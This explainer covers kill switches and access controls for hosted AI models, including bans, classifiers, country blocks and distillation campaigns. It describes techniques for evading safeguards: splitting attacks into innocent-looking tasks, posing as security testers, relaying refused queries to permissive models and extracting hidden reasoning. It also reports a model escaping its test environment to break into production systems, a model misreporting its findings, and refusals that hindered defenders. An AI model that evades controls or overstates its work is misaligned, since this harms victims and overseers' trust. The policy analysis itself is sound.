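# Kill switches for proprietary AI models: use against proliferation, and who should hold them

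## What a kill switch for a hosted AI model is

A kill switch for an artificial intelligence (AI) model is any prearranged way to quickly stop the model or cut off some users' access to it. It may be technical, such as a command that takes servers offline, or legal, such as a government's authority to make a company give that command. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares kill switches to the emergency shutdown systems that halt processes at refineries and chemical plants when conditions become hazardous.

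A kill switch is easiest to build for a model that runs only on computers its owner controls. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to their most capable models this way, and each can withdraw it from one customer, a whole country or everyone. Governments have taken an interest in kill switches because these models can help an attacker break into computer networks and might help someone make a biological weapon. People disagree about whether withdrawing access keeps such abilities from spreading, and about who should have the authority to order it.

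### Weights, APIs and hosting

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns a question into an answer. Training sets the weights, usually over weeks or months of computation on thousands of specialised chips. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing power can run the model. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it. As Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, this makes the sites that could run a given system smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than the sites that could have produced it.

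If a developer publishes a model's weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can download it. The developer cannot recall the copies, and users can retrain theirs to remove safety features. A hosted model stays on servers that the developer or a cloud partner controls, so customers never receive the weights. They use the model over the internet, through either a chat website or an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests and receive answers.

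### The path of one request

Suppose a programmer at a software firm asks a hosted model to look for security flaws in some code. The firm's software sends the request to the API of the model's developer, along with a key, a long secret string that identifies the firm's account. The developer's systems look up the account. If the developer has suspended it, the firm has used up its allowance, or the request comes from an internet address in a country the developer does not serve, the systems reject the request and return an error message. The developer can therefore cut off a single customer just by changing that customer's account record.

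A request that passes the account check usually goes to a safety classifier, a smaller automated system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it rates as dangerous. The programmer's question is hard to classify because an attacker would ask about somebody else's code in much the same words. The developer can make the classifier stricter for everyone or only for unvetted customers. A block stops a single exchange but leaves the account open, so the user can try again with different wording, which is called a jailbreak if it gets past the safeguards.

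Routing software then passes the request to one of many groups of servers, each with a copy of the weights loaded into its chips' memory. The chips compute the answer, a process called inference. To stop the model for everyone, the developer can remove it from the routing system or shut down the server programs that run it. The weights remain in storage, so the developer can bring the model back later. The developer can also send the traffic to a weaker model.

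The machines that run a hosted model often belong to a cloud provider, which rents them to the developer and can disconnect them. Some cloud providers also sell access to the model to their own customers. The provider then has those customers' account records, so the developer may need its help to remove one of them.

The precision of a cut-off depends on what these records contain. An account record holds a payment method, perhaps a company name, and the internet addresses that requests come from, but seldom proof of citizenship. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to withdraw its two latest models from everyone who was not an American national. Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so it withdrew the models worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

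### Levels of intervention

The CSET explainer sorts kill switches by the level at which they act, from the hardware and buildings a model needs up to the software and communications it works through. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the organisations that have technical control of the switch and can carry out a shutdown order. An owner need not be the model's developer. Actions at every level can be targeted or broad. On the network, for example, an operator can block one IP address (the number that identifies a machine on the internet) or disconnect many machines.

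In a white paper for Brown University, Colgan and colleagues list the parties who would have to act at successive stages if an AI system escaped its operator's control. The list also applies when a person misuses a hosted model, because the same parties control the same equipment. The table combines this list with the distinctions in the CSET explainer and adds the chip-level switches that several groups have proposed.

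| Level | Who has technical control | Narrow action | Broad action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Developer, or a cloud provider that sells access | Suspend one user | Suspend every user in a region |
| Model | Developer | Disable one capability | Stop all inference |
| Network | Developer and cloud provider for their own connections; internet carriers and exchanges beyond them | Block one IP address | Disconnect a whole facility |
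| Data centre | Operator of the site; the electricity utility for grid power | Disconnect one chip | Shut down the building |
| Chip (proposed) | Manufacturer or regulator that issues a licence | Let one chip's licence lapse | Let the licences of many chips lapse |

The developer of a hosted model can rely mostly on controls at the account and model levels, because it can use them alone and without touching anyone else's equipment. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, says in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026) that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial". In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) agree that shutdown is fairly straightforward while a system remains inside data centres, but doubt that anyone could do it once copies had spread across personal computers.

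Companies that use AI agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks by itself, can buy their own kill switch. The software company Salesforce sells one through its MuleSoft business. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes how an operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, an entire company account. It works by blocking the credentials the agent needs. This kind of switch affects only that company's agents, so everyone else can still use the underlying model.

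Interventions closer to the power supply are less precise and no more certain to work. A data centre that runs the target model may also serve hospitals and banks. Colgan and colleagues describe cutting electricity as the least precise and most costly response, and as unreliable, because backup power kept data centres running in two recent events after they lost their grid connection. Outside parties trying to disconnect the network would have to close every path into the building. Many private firms control those paths, and the legal authority to compel them is untested or poorly suited to the purpose.

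Chip-level switches do not yet exist in the form their proponents want. The Center for a New American Security's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed that a security module in each data-centre chip should require a licence key, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew at intervals. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security circuits through the chip. Each circuit sends a single-use number, or "nonce", to an authoriser, who uses a secret key to approve continued operation. Without a recent approval, the circuit disables the logic around it. The design relies on permission lapsing because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. Opponents of the idea include the Center for Data Innovation, which published *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI*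 (2024). For a hosted model whose developer cooperates, a chip licence adds little, since the developer can already stop its own servers. It would matter if the developer refused to stop them, or if somebody stole the weights and ran them elsewhere.

Choosing among these levels requires information that may be scarce in an emergency. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that whoever issues an order should know where the incident comes from, which mechanism would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that mechanism and how to reach them, and how to verify the result. An attacker who uses a commercial model through an ordinary account is easier to stop, because restricting API access or filtering IP addresses may be enough. Stopping an agent that has left its test environment without the operator noticing could require several broader actions at once, by organisations that have never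 worked together.

### Steps short of full shutdown

The most detailed official list of intermediate steps is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July. It would have the Secretary of Homeland Security consider requiring developers to be able to carry out a graduated response, matched to a risk's severity and immediacy.

The mildest step is throttling, which means slowing the model's output, limiting users' access or giving the model fewer chips. An attacker who depends on thousands of automated requests loses much of the benefit of using the model, while most other users just wait longer. A developer can also disable or restrict one capability. Google did something similar when it limited an image-recognition service's facial recognition to a fixed set of celebrities and restricted which customers could use it.

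Returning to an earlier version is suitable when the danger arrived with the newest model. Customers keep a working service, with some loss of quality, if the developer has kept the older model ready to run. Under the bill, this is a fallback for operations that depend on the model, and the Secretary must weigh the risk that any measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

Other steps target particular users. The bill would require developers to be able to suspend an account, a user or a "use pattern". Suspending a use pattern would let a company block a recognisable way of working even when the people behind it keep opening new accounts. The bill does not list suspending a region separately, but companies can do so at the account check by refusing addresses, payment methods or corporate owners from that region. This blocks every harmless user there and misses a determined user who connects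 from elsewhere.

Even a full shutdown under the bill would be reversible, since a company under an emergency order would have to preserve the weights. Representative Ted Lieu, who introduced the bill, sees the June 2026 order as the reason to have graduated options. Lieu wrote that officials then had no option between doing nothing and a shutdown felt around the world. Companies may also need the milder options, because a step that inconveniences one customer is easier to take than one that closes the product. Vermeer told Hall that a firm has poor incentives to use a kill switch, even when building one is trivial, because it would lose business and ground to competitors. But more options also mean more decisions, and Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School whom Hall also interviewed, thinks the controls will fail at any company that has not decided beforehand how it will respond.

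### Non-proliferation and structured access

Non-proliferation is policy that keeps a dangerous capability from spreading to more states or groups. The term comes from nuclear arms control. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for a claim to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. Enforcement relies heavily on tracking physical material such as enriched uranium.

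In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply the non-proliferation model to AI. They propose tracking advanced chips as governments track uranium, guarding the weights of the most capable models as states guard weapons designs, and having companies put safeguards on the models they offer to detect and prevent malicious use. Cutting off access to a hosted model belongs with those safeguards. The strategy is aimed at terrorists and small pariah states. The authors think it implausible to secure weights against a rival superpower's spies. They also think that publicly releasing weights that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by such a rival, because published weights are "irreversibly proliferated". How well a kill switch serves non-proliferation therefore depends on whom it is meant to keep out.

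The argument that hosting suits this purpose goes back to Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, a chapter written at the University of Oxford when OpenAI's GPT-3 was the leading example of a model available only through an API. Shevlane notes that software is both information, which people can copy and inspect, and a tool, which they can use. A developer can let people use the tool while keeping the information, and Shevlane calls this kind of controlled interaction structured access. It combines controls on use, such as vetting and monitoring customers, setting quotas and blocking those who break the rules, with controls that prevent users from modifying or reproducing the model to escape the controls on use.

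Shevlane argues against the alternative of publishing some information and withholding the rest, because instructions for making something useful cannot be limited so that the recipient can do only good with them. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive text. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate replies. Users could do nothing with the model without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had full use of it. Publishers also cannot take information back or stop recipients from passing it on. A hosted service avoids both problems, since the developer can change the rules, withdraw a capability or close an account long after release.

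A kill switch for a hosted model can only partly prevent proliferation. Barnett and colleagues list structured access among their measures against proliferation and see no technological hurdle to it, but they rate the security of model weights one grade lower, as still needing significant effort. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without passing the account check. A customer can also train a new model on a hosted model's answers, a technique known as distillation, which copies part of the ability without the weights. Shevlane suggests quotas as a partial defence. Other developers may reach the same ability independently, and open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by months. A cut-off also cannot undo past use, so an attacker keeps any working attack code obtained before losing the account.

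### The power to stop and the power to keep running

Discussions of who should "hold the switch" often confuse two powers. The power to stop is the authority to have a model, or a user's access to it, shut off. A regulator worried about an attack wants this power. The power to keep running is the authority or technical means to prevent someone else from shutting off one's own access. A foreign hospital or ministry that depends on an American model for its work wants this second power.

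When governments share a kill switch, the number that must consent to a stop determines whether any one of them can stop the model or prevent a stop. Suppose *n* governments share authority over a model and stopping it requires the consent of *k* of them. Any *k* governments can then stop the model, and any *n* − *k* + 1 can prevent a stop by withholding consent. With five governments and *k* = 1, each can stop the model alone, but none can protect its own access alone. With *k* = 5, any one government can keep a dangerous model available by refusing consent. With *k* = 3, stopping the model takes three governments, and so does preventing a stop.

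A vote also offers little protection if one member can ignore it. The country that hosts the servers can seize or disconnect them regardless of the rule, and a veto over shutdown orders does not oblige a company to keep selling its product. The surest way for a member to keep the model running is to have a copy of the weights on servers the other party cannot control. This conflicts with non-proliferation, because each additional copy is another that thieves could steal and that the original developer cannot switch off.

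Shevlane acknowledges the complaint that structured access concentrates power in developers, and answers it with the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between freedoms and powers. People given unrestricted copies of a model are free to use it but gain no power over how others use it. On this view, the way to spread power is to place decisions about access inside a wider system of governance. The foreign hospital wants what Hohfeld called an immunity, which is protection against someone else's power.

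Several kinds of holder are possible:

- The developer knows the model best and can act fastest, though it loses revenue when it does.
- A cloud provider controls the machines and sometimes the customer accounts, and can act if the developer will not.
- The government of the developer's home country can give the company orders that bind it everywhere it operates. The campaign group behind ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* wants governments to have switches of their own, so that a regulator could stop several companies' systems at once.
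- The government of a country where people use the model can forbid its sale there, but has little hold over servers abroad.
- A group of governments could share the authority by treaty or contract, under a voting rule like those above.
- An independent body could decide who gets access to which capabilities; Shevlane imagines one that hosts many developers' models and applies common standards.

An AI safety institute is a possible candidate for this last role. Such institutes are government bodies that test advanced models, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Seoul Statement of Intent, a 2024 agreement among governments, describes their work as safety research, testing and guidance, in a passage quoted by LawAI, a legal research organisation. That description does not include the power to stop a model or to keep one running.

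## How AI companies cut off individual attackers

Suspending one user's account is the narrowest kill switch, and AI companies use it routinely. Anthropic has studied 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The study includes only bans for which Anthropic had enough detail to examine the attackers' techniques. The most common use of AI was making attack tools such as malware, which 67.3% of the accounts had done, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary of the study by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

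### From suspicion to ban

The ban comes fairly late in a longer process, which Anthropic describes on its *Threat Intelligence* page. Automated tools, enforcement staff, outside partners or public sources first draw attention to an account. Investigators then review its activity to learn what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user is. After banning the accounts involved, the company adjusts its classifiers and shares what it has learned with governments and other firms. Competitors also share tips. In one case from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), OpenAI's tip about a repeat offender on its own platform led Anthropic to an account that was mass-producing political posts in Kenya.

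A company can ban an account for breaking its rules without knowing who owns it. Identifying the attacker still helps investigators find the rest of a group's accounts, and it helps governments know whom to look for. Notifying victims is a separate task, and in the best-documented case it was probably as important as the ban.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into computer networks. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the company attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions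 succeeded.

The operators chose the targets and built software that divided each attack into small technical tasks for separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the operators claimed to work for cybersecurity firms that were testing defences. Claude mapped networks, looked for flaws, wrote attack code, tried stolen credentials and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations per second. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a way in, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. Claude also reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check its claims.

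Anthropic eventually detected the campaign because of its sustained volume of activity. The company gave no start date for the campaign, so the delay before detection is unknown. In the ten days after detection, its investigators worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities.

The bans stopped the group from using those accounts to continue its attacks, but they could not undo the intrusions. In one data theft, Claude had created a hidden user account on the victim's system so that the attackers could return. Anthropic also found evidence that the group had handed lasting access to other teams. Only the victim can remove an intruder's account from its server, and it has to know the account exists first. Anthropic could not tell whether the group carried on with another company's model, since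 it sees only the use of Claude.

### A platform that returned within days

A 2026 case shows that a ban may barely hinder a determined operator. In May, Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, to study how it spreads and evades immunity. Such research can help develop vaccines, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. The company was concerned because the application described civilian research planned for a military institute.

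The classifier had blocked every exchange related to the request, but Anthropic investigated further. It found a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where it does not offer Claude. The platform sent their traffic through American servers and used a service with zero data retention, so nobody kept the content of the requests. When Claude was likely to refuse a question, the platform could send it to a competitor's model.

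Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and told other affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days. Within weeks, the platform's developer was using consumer subscriptions registered to new identities, while the scientists still reached Claude through partners that retained no data. Claude wrote much of the code for redirecting biology questions to more permissive models, because the developer described the task as a fix for excessive refusals. The chikungunya research also advanced, and Claude helped edit its write-ups.

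In this case the classifier was more effective than the ban because it stopped the original request, while the ban removed accounts that the operator could easily replace. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions, so outsiders cannot check its view of how dangerous the research was.

### What a ban can prevent

An attacker can do a lot of damage before a company notices. In 2026, criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands money for it, went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Detection can take weeks. One attacker in the same group used a stolen AI key for roughly three weeks. A French-speaking activist used only stolen keys to attack European political parties and media for a month, and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. A stolen key makes an attacker's requests look like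 the customer's. Cutting off that key also stops the customer's own software from working until the customer gets a new one.

A ban will therefore seldom prevent the first theft in a fast attack. It can prevent later ones, and it is more useful the longer the attacker still needs the model. Anthropic banned a French advertising agency that was using Claude to write articles for about 70 fake news sites, before the sites had built a real audience. A group developing guided weapons in northern Yemen went back to Claude within hours of an apparently failed rocket test to work out what had gone wrong. Losing Claude presumably hurt the group, although the simulation tools it had already built work without Claude.

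Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. The ban interrupted the consultant's design work but came too late to affect the finished system, which runs on local computers with local AI models.

### Fable 5's layered safeguards

Because bans come late, developers also try to block dangerous answers when a user asks for them. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with its strictest safeguards up to that time. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organisations because it can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people.

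Fable 5 is trained to decline dangerous requests, and classifiers add a second layer of protection. SC Media describes a two-stage check. A probe screens the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while handling a request, for signs of misuse. A classifier then makes the final decision on anything the probe flags.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains where the company sets its threshold for blocking requests. Its classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of attacks on several software flaws, and ambiguous ones, such as finding security flaws. They also block a band of requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this band a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wide margin means the classifiers miss fewer harmful requests. It also means a weak jailbreak may unlock only harmless answers,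 which is how Anthropic described the jailbreak that prompted the government's June order.

When a flagged request concerns cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, the system passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing it outright, and tells the user. Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic reported at launch that this fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions.

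The last layer is investigation after an attack. Anthropic announced that it would keep all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including traffic through cloud partners. An attacker can spread a project over many sessions and accounts, as the 2025 espionage group did, so that no single exchange looks alarming. Investigators can find the pattern only if they still have the earlier exchanges to compare. Anthropic promised not to train models on this data and to log every time an employee looked at it.

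Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thinks such jailbreaks are probably impossible to rule out, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch people before they use a jailbreak at scale. The classifiers also make bans more effective, because every failed attempt gives investigators more evidence.

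Some evidence suggests that the layers work. In another case from May 2026, a researcher planned experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals, and the classifiers confined the work to two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judged that these gave mainly clerical help. It also found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026. But Fable 5 was available for only about two of those nine months, and Anthropic may have missed some misuse. Classifiers can also fail unnoticed for a long time. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's assessment, describes an eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemistry and biology that Anthropic had previously missed.

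### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Developers and governments had no agreed way to tell a minor jailbreak from an emergency. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 at the start of July, it proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The first two of its four criteria measure what an attacker gains, and the other two measure how soon the jailbreak could become a practical problem.

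| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Even experts work much faster |
| Breadth | The technique helps with a narrow task | The same technique works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already widely available online |

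Suppose somebody posts a jailbreak prompt that works the first time, but only gets the model to point out flaws that weaker models can also find. The jailbreak would score high on the last two criteria and low on the first two. The company should fix it, but would have little reason to withdraw the model. A jailbreak's score can also fall without any change to the model, because the first criterion compares the jailbreak with other tools available at the time.

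Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws. Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, such as one that attackers are using to devastate a power grid. The June proposal did not specify the score at which a government should step in or who would settle a disagreement about the score.

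### Access for verified users

In biology, as in cybersecurity, the wording of a request often does not reveal its purpose. In two of Anthropic's 2026 biology cases, researchers used Claude to study or redesign venoms and toxins, mostly with medical aims, but the work could also have led to new poisons. Anthropic's classifier let most of it through by design, because it was built to keep novices from making known biological weapons. The company concluded that a classifier alone cannot both allow the benefits and prevent the harm, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through "trusted user programs".

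Under such a programme, people or organisations apply for access, and the company checks their identity and work before relaxing the safeguards for that field only. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which announced the models' September 2026 update, describes two programmes. The Cyber Verification Program gives defenders looser cyber safeguards on some of the company's less powerful models, and Anthropic plans to add Mythos-class models. The Life Sciences Verification Program offers Mythos 5.1 to professional researchers. Anthropic enrolled that programme's first participants in partnership with the US government, and at launch only a set of American organisations had access to Mythos 5.1.

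Verifying users' identities makes a ban harder to evade, because a laboratory cannot easily acquire a new institutional identity, while someone who loses an ordinary account can open another with a new email address. The company can also withdraw the sensitive capability and leave the user with the ordinary service.

However, verified accounts are more attractive to thieves. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that was not yet public. The attacker had earlier stolen an AI vendor's keys but never reached the model. Vetting may also shut out some honest users, such as independent researchers with no institution to vouch for them.

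### Costs to defenders and to privacy

A wide safety margin produces many false alarms. At launch, Fable 5 handed most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model. The classifier that Anthropic added after the June order also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. By September the company had narrowed its safeguards. Users of Claude Code could expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cyber safeguards, partly because Anthropic now let Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities, though it still redirected requests to write exploits. Harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology triggered the biology safeguards 85% less often, but research questions still went to weaker models.

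Refusals harm defenders most during an attack. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, but the model refused. Switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, delayed the company's response. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, calls such delays a "safety penalty" and argues that they affect only defenders, because attackers can choose models that do not refuse. It recommends that security teams measure how often their model refuses and keep another one ready.

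Talos also says that state-sponsored attackers banned by AI companies moved to models on their own machines, but it names no examples. In one of Anthropic's cases, however, the operator of the chikungunya platform sent some questions to more permissive models but still went to considerable trouble to regain access to Claude. This suggests that hosted models remained useful to some of the people companies were trying to exclude.

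Monitoring also reduces privacy. Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found it hard to use a model whose developer kept their data for 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned customers that safety monitoring was now close to "potential government visibility".

In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a compromise, which The Stack likens to a policy OpenAI had introduced a month earlier. Businesses can keep the records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff review them. This should work well when an outsider has stolen a customer's key, since the customer wants to stop the thief. It offers less protection if the customer is misusing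 the model. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no data retention.

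## How companies block whole countries, and how access leaks back

Unlike a ban on an attacker, a country block shuts people out because of where they are or who owns their employer, and most of them have done nothing wrong. China is the largest case. OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell to customers in mainland China, and for most of their models this is the companies' own decision. As of July 2026, US export law did not forbid selling advanced AI software to Chinese firms, apart from limits on a few of the newest models, according to InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times investigation.

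### Checking locations, payments and owners

A developer enforces its list of supported countries by checking each account's internet addresses and the country of the bank that issued its payment card. Both are easy to disguise. A user in Shanghai can send requests through a rented server in Los Angeles and pay with somebody else's card.

Anthropic has also looked for less obvious signs of a user's location. *Anthropic拟全面封禁地下通道* (2026), from the Chinese outlet Xinzhiyuan, reports that the security researcher Adnane Khan found a hidden check in Claude Code. If the user had set the program to send requests through an intermediary, it checked the computer's time zone. When the zone matched one of interest, the program replaced the hyphens in the date it sent to the model with slashes, and the apostrophe in "Today's" with a lookalike character. Users were unlikely to notice the change, but Anthropic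 could recognise it when the request arrived. An Anthropic engineer confirmed the finding, described the code as an experiment from March, and said the next version would remove it.

China had never been on OpenAI's list of supported countries, but many developers there had used its API anyway. In June 2024 OpenAI warned them that it would start blocking their traffic on 9 July. The absence of OpenAI's products encouraged the growth of Chinese models from companies such as Alibaba and Baidu, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).

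In September 2025, Anthropic added an ownership test that bars any organisation controlled from an unsupported region through its ownership, wherever it operates. This includes any firm more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions. For example, if a Chinese company owns a Singapore holding company that owns 60% of a British firm, the British firm loses access. The rule was the first public move of this kind by a major American AI company, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025). It is harder to apply than a country list because an account record seldom shows who owns the customer.

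The other large developers have not followed. In July 2026, OpenAI and Google confirmed that they supplied AI to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*). All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of firms it accuses of ties to the Chinese military. According to *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (The News International, 2026), the sales were legal because export controls target particular entities and places, not the technology itself.

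OpenAI told the Financial Times that it serves Chinese-owned firms in places where it can monitor their compliance and detect distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. The month before, it had cut off API users linked to Alibaba because it suspected distillation, and had told the US government. Google bans distillation in its terms of use. It acknowledged that users can easily get around purely geographic restrictions.

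Anthropic excludes customers based on who owns them, while OpenAI waits for evidence of misuse. OpenAI's approach lets a suspect company use the model for longer, but gives it less reason to hide its name. Anthropic's approach can deny access sooner, but an excluded company may still get in through thousands of accounts in other people's names.

### Subsidiaries, clouds and transfer stations

Chinese companies found several ways around the ownership rule. Ant Group and ByteDance reportedly used overseas entities and cloud services to reach Claude (Chang, 2026, *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*). In one arrangement that Xinzhiyuan describes, a subsidiary in Singapore buys a corporate account and engineers in China use it through the company's internal network, so Anthropic sees a customer in Singapore. In another, employees open personal accounts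 abroad and their employer pays for them.

A third route is through Microsoft's Azure cloud, which sells access to Claude and other models. The Singapore subsidiary signs a contract with Microsoft, which keeps the account records. The subsidiary then passes on requests from China.

Smaller users tend to rely on resellers called "transfer stations". These resellers open many accounts, often with false identities and stolen cards or API keys, and sell access to people the developer would reject. Large companies rarely use them because the reseller could read their code and business plans. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes networks that spread their traffic across Anthropic's API and several cloud platforms, and replace each account as soon as it is banned. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

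Most people who get in this way probably want help with ordinary work. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research projects, mostly civilian science. In one exception, a customer of a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated clients spent about an hour using Claude Opus 5 to write a grant application for work on live orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed it because the research aimed to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

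Anthropic began a new crackdown around the start of July 2026. According to Xinzhiyuan, it banned many individual and team accounts without warning. By September it could demand proof of identity from accounts that showed signs of resale or of use from China, Russia or Iran, and it banned those that failed to provide it. Evading the block generally breaks a contract with Anthropic, so the company's main penalty is another ban. A reseller that steals cards or keys also commits a crime, but its customers may be in countries where American police have little reach.

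### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation turns temporary access to a model into a lasting gain, even though the weights never leave the developer's servers. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. When a competitor does it without permission, closing the competitor's accounts stops it from collecting new answers to train on, but doesn't remove what its model has already learned. If the competitor publishes that model's weights, anyone can download them.

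The most useful answers include reasoning, the steps a model writes before its conclusion, because the second model can then learn those steps as well as the result. Anthropic withholds most of Claude's raw reasoning for this reason. Its API sends customers a "thinking signature", a reference that lets the system look up the reasoning later in the conversation. According to Anthropic, two Chinese developers, Moonshot and DeepSeek, saved these signatures, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into full text. Another laboratory tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting reasoning. Nearly all failed, but it used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

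### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

Anthropic published its first accusations in February, reporting that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said they were mainly trying to copy Claude's skill at coding, using software tools and carrying out long tasks. In June it told US senators in a letter that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, Lawfare reported. Its September report covered seven companies.

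| Company | Exchanges in the February disclosure | Exchanges in the September report | Method described in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not included | 151 million, May to July | Made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | Sent its own customers' requests to Claude and saved answers |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July | Forwarded selected customers' requests and extracted reasoning |
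| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not included | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July | Recorded Claude's reasoning, then had Claude clean it for training |
| Xiaomi | Not included | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April | Replayed its customers' sessions through Claude |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | Set up a proxy service through a shell company |
| SenseTime | Not included | No count | Bought transcripts from data vendors |

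The Alibaba count in the table overlaps with the one in the June letter, so the two cannot be added together.

Anthropic found the February campaigns by looking for patterns across accounts. A request for expert data analysis looks innocent until tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. To identify the companies responsible, investigators compared IP addresses, request metadata and the servers involved. Some of Moonshot's request metadata matched the public profiles of its senior staff. DeepSeek's accounts had shared payment methods and synchronized activity, and Anthropic traced them to particular researchers. Other AI firms had seen some of the same groups on their own systems.

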